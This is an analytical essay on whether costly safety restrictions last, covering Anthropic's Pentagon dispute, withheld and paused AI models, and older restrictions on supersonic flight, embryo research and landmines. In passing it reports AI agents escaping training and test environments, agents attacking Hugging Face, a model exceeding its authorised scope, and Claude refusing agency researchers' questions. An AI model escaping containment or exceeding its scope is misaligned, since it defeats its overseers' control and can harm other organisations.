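Two courts have disagreed about why the Pentagon acted, which affects how much of the damage to Anthropic counts as a cost of the restrictions.

On 27 August a federal court in California ruled that the Pentagon had misused one procurement law and unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for speaking out about military AI. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld the ban under a different law by two votes to one. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the majority attributed the ban to failed contract negotiations and found no causal link to Anthropic's public statements. The majority also held that a supplier can be a risk without intending harm, while the dissenting judge thought the law required malicious intent. In mid-November Anthropic was still waiting to hear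 whether the full appeals court would reconsider the case.

If the appeals court is right, Anthropic lost the business because it kept the two terms. If the California court is right, its public criticism was also part of the reason, and a company that quietly kept the same terms might have lost less.

The appeals case also produced some evidence that Anthropic's limits on military use had an effect. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) describes the Pentagon's complaints that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency and that Anthropic had objected that a potential operation would violate its terms. This is weaker evidence than an inspection would be, because Anthropic later resolved the refusals and outsiders can't audit classified work.

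### What the refusal cost

Anthropic disclosed in the prospectus for its November public share sale that government agencies provided less than 1 per cent of its annual revenue, according to Mint's *Anthropic warns government views of its AI could affect business*. Its revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was about $33 billion, and 1 per cent of that is about $330 million. Under the coding scheme proposed earlier, the two terms would probably fall into the cheapest category.

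That figure may be too low. Anthropic published it months after the ban began, so some government customers had already left. The figure also excludes private contractors that stopped using Claude in their Pentagon work. Anthropic warned investors that it could suffer "material revenue losses" and that customers might delay purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts.

Other evidence suggests that the damage was limited. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) wrote on 5 March that the ban covered only customers' use of Claude as a direct part of Pentagon contracts, so the vast majority of customers were unaffected. He had an interest in reassuring customers, but he wrote this before anyone knew how the dispute would end. Anthropic's revenue then grew by 145 per cent in the second quarter, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization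 risks*.

*The Trillion-Dollar Pause* argues that Anthropic paid "a real and continuing price" for a safety position that spring. That seems right, but the company could easily afford it. The refusal shows that Anthropic would give up a large customer to keep a restriction, but it doesn't show that the company would give up a large share of its income.

### Models held back from the public

In April 2026 Anthropic limited access to a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because it judged the model too dangerous to release to the public. According to *AI, at a Crossroads*, the model had found serious vulnerabilities in every major operating system and web browser.

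Holding back a new model can be expensive for Anthropic. Yeni Şafak, citing the prospectus, reports that models less than six months old brought in more than 80 per cent of the latest quarter's revenue. But some observers thought Anthropic had exaggerated the danger. If they were right, the company gave up less than it seemed to and got free publicity for its next models.

By June, customers were using two newer models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. A researcher would have to find out whether these gave the public the abilities that Anthropic had withheld in April. If they did, Anthropic loosened the restriction after about two months. If Anthropic had blocked the dangerous abilities, it replaced its limit on access with limits on what the models would do.

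Anthropic then switched both models off for all its customers because the US Commerce Department had imposed worldwide export restrictions on the models. It restored them when the department lifted the restrictions. The shutdown may have cost a lot, but we can't use it to judge Anthropic's willingness to hold back, because the company was obeying an order.

When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September, the public version refused advanced requests about hacking, and only a small group of testers could use the model's full cyber capabilities. This probably cost OpenAI much less than withholding the whole model, since most customers don't need an AI that can break into computers. The launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), also sets out plans to widen access and make the safeguards less restrictive. OpenAI may therefore partly loosen the restrictions next, but that would be evidence of usefulness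 pressure only if the danger hadn't fallen in the meantime.

OpenAI also shelved the October release of a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), reported that the model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI was free to release it anyway, but a release would be public, so compliance is easy to check. It is less clear what the decision cost OpenAI, because a business that lets an agent handle its email doesn't want one that exceeds its instructions. A company that cared only about profit might also have held this model back.

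### Pauses that ended

OpenAI paused some of its training twice in 2026. In August it announced a two-week halt to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, for models it was preparing to release. *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that OpenAI also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August. OpenAI paused some training again in September, after a model escaped from its offline training environment, and that pause ended on 1 October.

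Both pauses came after incidents. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* reports that OpenAI's teams had seen signs of agents breaking out of test environments as early as May. The attack on Hugging Face came in July, and OpenAI announced its first pause in August. Knowing about the danger may not have been enough to make OpenAI pause before its agents publicly harmed another company.

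These pauses don't fit the earlier outcome categories well. OpenAI never promised to stop for good, so it didn't abandon anything by restarting. But a two-week pause that ends as intended can't usefully be counted as surviving either. Researchers should record it as *completed* and check whether the company met its own condition for restarting. In September, OpenAI's condition was that it felt confident in its additional safeguards, and only OpenAI could judge whether it did.

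### Anthropic's announcement of 30 November

Eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei published an essay announcing several restrictions. Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities, by at least six weeks, from November to January. It would also wait 14 days before using any newly trained frontier model to help build more capable ones. Scripps News also reported that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models, and that Amodei called the resulting delays "costly".

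Amodei said that no safety incident had prompted Anthropic to delay the release of its next AI model, and that the company would extend the delay if safety and security hadn't improved enough by January. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the company was also moving more than 100 employees from building models to work such as alignment and security.

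Nobody outside Anthropic knows what the delay will cost. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion, or about $1.3 billion a week. If the new model would have raised sales by 10 per cent, which is a guess, launching it six weeks late would lose about $780 million, a little over 1 per cent of a year's revenue.

Anthropic must also keep paying for its computers. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* reports that one set of contracts will cost about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is available, or about $4.3 billion over six weeks. The company can avoid wasting most of that money by using the machines to serve customers. It has also continued smaller-scale research during the delay, and Amodei acknowledged that this would make up for some of the lost time, according to UA.News' *A six-week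 pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026).

The 14-day wait slows research even less. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* cites a METR study which found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. At that rate, researchers would lose only about seven days' progress if they had no AI at all for 14 days. But they can keep using the previous model. If the new one would make them 20 per cent faster than the old one, they would lose a little over two days' progress.

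Amodei thinks the law should require Anthropic and its competitors to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days, much longer than the wait Anthropic accepted on its own. UNN attributes the difference to investors' demands for new models. The difference is good evidence of usefulness pressure, whether the pressure came from investors or from fear of falling behind.

Mowshowitz had predicted something similar. After reading the prospectus in October, he concluded that Anthropic wouldn't slow frontier AI development alone, and that it was playing down its willingness to "pay real costs for safety". The six-week delay in November partly contradicts him, since it didn't depend on any rival matching it, but it is a modest exception.

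### Did investors punish the delay?

Anthropic's shares rose by about 7 per cent when the market opened after the announcement. The delay may not have been a sacrifice if investors thought it would make the company more valuable.

The rise in the share price is hard to interpret, though. Anthropic had already disclosed a training delay over security concerns in its October prospectus, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*, so part of the news may have been old. Rumours had also spread over the weekend that Anthropic had found a way to defeat encryption, and investors may have been relieved that the essay contained nothing worse. The shares had already been volatile, and had fallen below their initial price of $83 the week before.

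Investors also have less power over Anthropic than over most public companies. The L.A. Times article *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) reports that ordinary shareholders have no say in how the founders run it. They can sell their shares but can't vote for someone who would start training sooner. This weakens one of the ways Hermle and Leicht expected competition to wear down restrictions, although Anthropic may need to raise money again to pay its computing bills.

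### The sceptics' case

Critics can fairly object that Anthropic kept selling AI throughout. It updated its Mythos and Fable models in the months before the announcement, and the delay affects only a model that customers have never used. Depending on what counts as a "new advanced model", Anthropic could also release an improved version of an old model without breaking its commitment. Compliance with the 14-day wait will be hard to judge until the company finishes training another frontier model. METR, which agreed in October to evaluate Anthropic's safety practices, could check compliance from inside the company.

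Public pressure may also explain the delay. More than 100 protesters had gathered outside Anthropic's headquarters on the day its shares began trading, and several prominent safety researchers had broken with the company. Amodei denied that an incident caused the delay, but public pressure could still have influenced it. If the protests did matter, the delay is still a restriction that Anthropic chose, but it may last only as long as the protests do.

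Other critics suspect a commercial motive, because Amodei's essay also called for federal law to restrain the whole industry. In Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, the AI governance researcher Kristy Loke calls it "very suspicious timing" that American companies want to slow frontier AI development just as cheaper Chinese models threaten their sales. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute warns against letting them form a "safety cartel". David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, had accused Anthropic in 2025 of using fear to get regulations that suited it.

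Loke and von Thun both accept that the companies' worries about safety are genuine. People who sell no models have asked for similar rules. Ajeya Cotra of METR, who investigated the attack on Hugging Face, told Axios that the industry needs rules "enforced uniformly and fairly". UA.News also reports the economist Alex Tabarrok's reply that companies usually capture regulators slowly and in private, whereas the debate over AI rules is public.

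The critics are right that a law could help Anthropic by slowing its rivals. But until Congress passes one, Anthropic alone bears the cost of its delay, and a company that wanted only the law could have lobbied for it without delaying anything. Hoping for a commercial advantage, like the singers' goodwill in the earlier example, doesn't reduce the cost of the restriction, but it makes the case weak evidence of what a company would do with nothing to gain.

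### Nine months is not long

The restrictions still in force are censored cases. By early December 2026, Anthropic had kept its military terms for nine months after the refusal. Adding eight months for Mythos Preview, three for Astra's cyber limits, two for GPT-6.1 Astra and one for the November measures gives 23 months, or about two rule-years, assuming none has quietly ended.

If companies abandon 90 per cent of such restrictions within five years, at a constant hazard, the chance of seeing no abandonment in two rule-years is about 40 per cent. If they abandon only 30 per cent, it is about 87 per cent. Even this small difference isn't usable evidence here, because these cases were included in this group partly for having lasted.

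These cases can't yet count against the strict claim that every costly restriction falls within ten years, or against the prediction that nine in ten fall within five. They do contradict the cruder belief that a company will give way as soon as a restriction loses it an important customer. Anthropic faced a deadline and a threat and had an easy way out, but it refused to give way. Its November delay also contradicts the belief that no company will slow down unless its rivals do.

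This evidence slightly strengthens the comparative reading. In one week, Anthropic gave up a promise that might have stopped its work for years but kept terms that affected perhaps 1 per cent of its revenue. The evidence is only suggestive because the two restrictions differed in many other ways, including how clearly Anthropic had worded them.

The military terms could soon be a better test of whether usefulness pressure is a tendency. If the full appeals court upholds the ban and more contractors stop using Claude, the terms will cost Anthropic more, while autonomous weapons and mass surveillance will be no less dangerous. If the tendency exists, someone inside the company will probably then push harder for a compromise, even if Amodei keeps refusing.

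## Restrictions outside AI with decades of history

Google's weapons pledge lasted less than seven years, which was long for an AI restriction. Restrictions on older technologies have much longer histories. The United States has barred civil aircraft from flying faster than sound over its land since 1973. Since 1990, British law has forbidden scientists to grow human embryos in the laboratory for more than 14 days. More than 160 countries have given up anti-personnel landmines under a treaty that took effect in 1999. Each of these restrictions prevents something useful and has recently faced a serious challenge.

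These three hand-picked cases are a biased sample, because a restriction that nobody had challenged for decades wouldn't have qualified. They can show how much a verdict depends on the time limit, but not how often restrictions are abandoned.

The verdict also depends on what counts as abandoning a restriction. A strict definition requires that the restriction no longer have any effect. A lenient one includes any formal loosening, including one country's exit from a treaty, but not a proposal to loosen the restriction.

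### Supersonic flight over the United States

An aircraft flying faster than sound creates shock waves that people on the ground hear as a sonic boom. In the 1960s and 1970s the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American civil aviation, tested how booms affected the public, and people were furious. The FAA's *Enabling Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026) explains that this backlash led to a ban on civil supersonic flight. Researchers couldn't identify a level of boom that people would accept, so in 1973 the agency limited speed instead, prohibiting civil aircraft from exceeding Mach 1, the speed of sound, without special permission.

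The cost of the American ban on supersonic flight over land is hard to estimate. The British-French airliner Concorde flew at about Mach 2 over the Atlantic from 1976, but had to slow down over American land. Braniff, an American airline, tried flying it below the speed of sound between Washington and Dallas in 1979 and gave up the next year. After Concorde retired in 2003, no airline had a supersonic plane. The ban may have cost almost nothing after that, or it may have been the reason nobody built a successor. The FAA expects repeal to save about $2.4 million in paperwork, but that figure excludes the value of faster travel.

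On 6 June 2025 President Trump ordered the FAA to repeal the ban. The deadline was 3 December, according to the National Law Review's *FAA Proposes New Framework for Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026), but the agency didn't publish even a proposal until July 2026. Free Times' *FAA Moves to Lift 53-Year-Old Ban on Supersonic Flights Over Land* (2026) reports that the House of Representatives passed a bill with the same aim in March, and that the FAA hopes to finish its rules by mid-2027. The ban applies until a final rule replaces it.

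The proposal would replace the speed limit with a noise limit. Pressure from a boom could not exceed 0.11 pounds per square foot at the ground, compared with about 2 for Concorde. Pilots can meet this limit by flying at a height and speed at which the atmosphere bends the boom upwards before it reaches the ground, a technique called Mach cutoff. This leaves a low rumble, which NASA compared to background street noise. The technique works only at speeds slightly above that of sound, so a plane cruising at Concorde's speed would still break the rule.

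The FAA would be abandoning the restriction if it was a ban on flying faster than sound, but keeping it if it was a ban on exposing the public to sonic booms. The agency has a good argument for the second description, because it wrote in 1973 that it meant to prevent booms and that boomless flight might one day be possible. Because that purpose was written down at the start, it is much better evidence than one a company offers after launching a product.

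Even after repeal, a manufacturer couldn't get a new type of supersonic airliner certified until the FAA also set noise limits for take-off and landing. The agency proposed such limits in 1990 and dropped the proposal four years later. It proposed them again in 2020, then began working on an international standard.

### The 14-day limit on embryo research

A British government committee led by the philosopher Mary Warnock proposed the 14-day limit on human embryo research in 1984. Warnock admitted the number was partly arbitrary but wanted a limit that anyone could check. BioEdge's *Another call to abolish the 14-day rule for human embryo research* (2026) quotes her remark that "everyone can count up to 14".

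Parliament wrote the limit on human embryo research into the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990. According to the HFEA, the regulator the Act created, research must stop at 14 days or when the primitive streak appears, whichever comes first. The streak is the first visible sign of the line along which the body will form.

For about 25 years, the 14-day limit on embryo research restricted scientists almost not at all, because they could keep embryos alive for only about a week. Bristows' *Human embryo research* dates the change to 2016, when new techniques made it feasible to grow embryos for longer. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics, a British research body, says that scientists now destroy embryos at 14 days because the law requires it. The limit has therefore significantly restricted research for about 10 of its 36 years.

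The Progress Educational Trust, a charity that supports extending the 14-day limit, says the limit also discourages researchers from starting permitted projects that would come close to it.

Pressure to loosen the limit followed the new techniques. The International Society for Stem Cell Research (ISSCR) had included the limit in its guidelines since 2006 but relaxed it on 26 May 2021 (Genetic Literacy Project, *International guidance limiting human embryo research to 14 days has been relaxed*, 2021). The ISSCR now lets reviewers consider longer experiments case by case, but its guidelines can't override national law.

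In October 2023 the Dutch Health Council, which advises the government, recommended allowing research on embryos up to 28 days old. NL Times' *Health Council approves research on older embryos* (2023) gives the reasoning. Scientists know almost nothing about the period between the second and fourth weeks, when organs begin to form, but they can study later stages using tissue from abortions.

The HFEA recommended the same extension in 2024, according to BioNews' *UK regulator recommends extending human embryo research limit to 28 days*. In *HFEA Chief Executive Peter Thompson on the special status of the embryo*, Thompson acknowledged that some people who accept embryo research wanted scientists to learn more about the first 14 days before any extension.

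Parliament hasn't changed the limit. In a debate on 4 June 2026, a minister said the government had no time to reform the 1990 Act in that session (Parallel Parliament, 2026). The Nuffield Council has been reviewing the limit, and in early December 2026 its *Public dialogue* page still described it as applying to British research.

The Dutch parliament loosened one restriction on embryo research but kept another, the 14-day limit. Dutch scientists could previously study only embryos left over from fertility treatment, which were already too developed to show what happens in the first hours after fertilisation. On 10 November 2026 the Senate voted by 38 to 35 to let them create embryos for research, according to Infobae's *Países Bajos aprobó una ley que permite crear embriones humanos* (2026). The law lets scientists keep these embryos for no more than 14 days, although three years earlier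 parliament's own advisers had recommended doubling that limit.

### The landmine convention

An anti-personnel mine explodes when someone steps on it or comes near it, and can kill a farmer or a child decades after a war has ended. Members of the Ottawa Convention promise never to use, make, stockpile or transfer such mines. States began signing it in December 1997, and it took effect on 1 March 1999.

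Russia, China, the United States, India, Pakistan and both Koreas never joined the treaty. Many of the armies with the most use for mines therefore gave up nothing under it, as Downs and colleagues would have expected. The United States did adopt a partial ban. The Obama administration limited the use of mines to the Korean peninsula in 2014, the Trump administration lifted that limit in 2020, and the Biden administration restored it in 2022 but approved sending mines to Ukraine in 2024.

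Finland probably gave up more than most members. It stayed out of the convention for more than a decade because its army wanted mines to defend its border of about 1,300 kilometres with Russia. It joined in 2012 and destroyed about a million mines.

After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, minefields did much to stop Ukraine's 2023 counteroffensive. In March 2025 the defence ministers of Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania jointly recommended leaving the Ottawa Convention, which bans anti-personnel mines, and Finland announced soon afterwards that it also planned to leave. The three Baltic states left in December 2025, Finland in January 2026 and Poland in February. The convention had bound Lithuania for 22 years, Estonia for 21, Latvia for almost 20, and Finland and Poland for about 13.

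Ukraine is harder to classify. In July 2025 it told the United Nations that it was suspending the convention, which has no provision for suspension. Members can leave on six months' notice, but an exit can't take effect while the country is at war. Under the coding scheme proposed earlier, Ukraine's restriction would count as suspended at first, then as abandoned if the suspension lasted more than a year without an end date.

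Both sides of the argument can cite this history accurately, because the failure rate depends on which countries are counted. Someone who thinks restrictions last can point out that no country left the convention in its first 25 years, and that the five that did leave are only 3 per cent of its members. Someone who thinks usefulness pressure wins can reply that few members had much use for mines. All six NATO countries that share a land border with Russia (Norway, Finland, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland) had joined the convention, and five of them (83 per cent) left within three months of one another.

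An average exit rate would also mislead. By early 2026, members had been bound for roughly 4,000 country-years, so five exits give a rate of about 0.1 per cent a year. But the observed rate was zero for 26 years, then rose sharply for a small group of countries. A prediction based on the early record would have missed Finland's exit after the invasion.

### Verdicts at 10, 25 and 50 years

The table lists the ISSCR's guideline and Poland's membership separately because a society or a country can drop a restriction that others keep. "Both" means that the verdict is the same under the strict and lenient definitions.

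| Restriction and start | Definition | 10 years | 25 years | 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US supersonic ban, 1973 | Both | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| UK 14-day limit, 1990 | Both | Kept | Kept | Unknown until 2040 |
| ISSCR 14-day guideline, 2006 | Strict | Kept | Unknown until 2031 | Unknown until 2056 |
| ISSCR 14-day guideline, 2006 | Lenient | Kept | Abandoned in 2021 | Abandoned in 2021 |
| Landmine convention as a whole, 1999 | Strict | Kept | Kept | Unknown until 2049 |
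| Landmine convention as a whole, 1999 | Lenient | Kept | Kept | Abandoned in 2025 |
| Poland's landmine ban, 2013 | Both | Kept | Abandoned in 2026 | Abandoned in 2026 |

Every restriction in the table lasted at least ten years. If the FAA finishes its rule on time, the supersonic ban will end after 54 years. It would count as a success in a study with a 50-year cutoff but could count as a failure in one with a 55-year cutoff.

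The start date matters too. If researchers counted from 2016, when the British embryo limit began to constrain research, the limit would only just have reached ten years, and they couldn't judge until 2041 whether it had lasted 25.

Finland kept its ban on mines for more than 13 years, which contradicts the claim that actors abandon every burdensome restriction within ten. Norway's ban, in place since 1999, might contradict a version of the claim with a 25-year limit. But Norway's border with Russia is short and remote, and mines may be less useful to its army than to Finland's.

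### What came before each change

The FAA justifies its proposal partly by pointing out that pilots can now avoid sonic booms, which reduces the harm, and partly by citing greater interest in supersonic flight. The proposal is weak evidence of usefulness pressure, because a regulator that didn't care about the industry's profits might also replace a speed limit with a noise limit once quiet supersonic flight became possible.

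The timing is harder to explain by reduced harm alone. NASA had tested Mach cutoff in 2012, and Congress told the FAA in 2018 to take the lead on rules for supersonic aircraft. The order to repeal the ban came only in June 2025, four months after Boom Supersonic, which wants to sell supersonic airliners, demonstrated the technique. Before drafting its proposal, the FAA held eight listening sessions, all with manufacturers and trade associations. Commercial interest probably affected when the repeal was ordered, even if quieter flight made repeal defensible.

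In embryo research, the main change was that the time limit began to prevent more useful work. Critics give a 20-day embryo at least as much moral weight as they did in 1990. The ISSCR loosened its guideline five years after the new techniques arrived, but Britain and the Netherlands have kept their limits. The limits mostly burden scientists, so it makes sense that a society of scientists moved first. Legislators lose little by waiting and would have to defend an unpopular vote if they loosened the limits, so they are in much the same position as research ethics committees.

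The landmine withdrawals fit the claim about usefulness pressure best. Mines were as dangerous to civilians in 2025 as they had been in 1999, but a new threat had made them more useful to countries near Russia. Most of those countries left the treaty, while members far from Russia stayed. This is a better test than most because the threat came from outside the countries that left. But the same threat prompted all the withdrawals, and four of the five countries planned their exits together.
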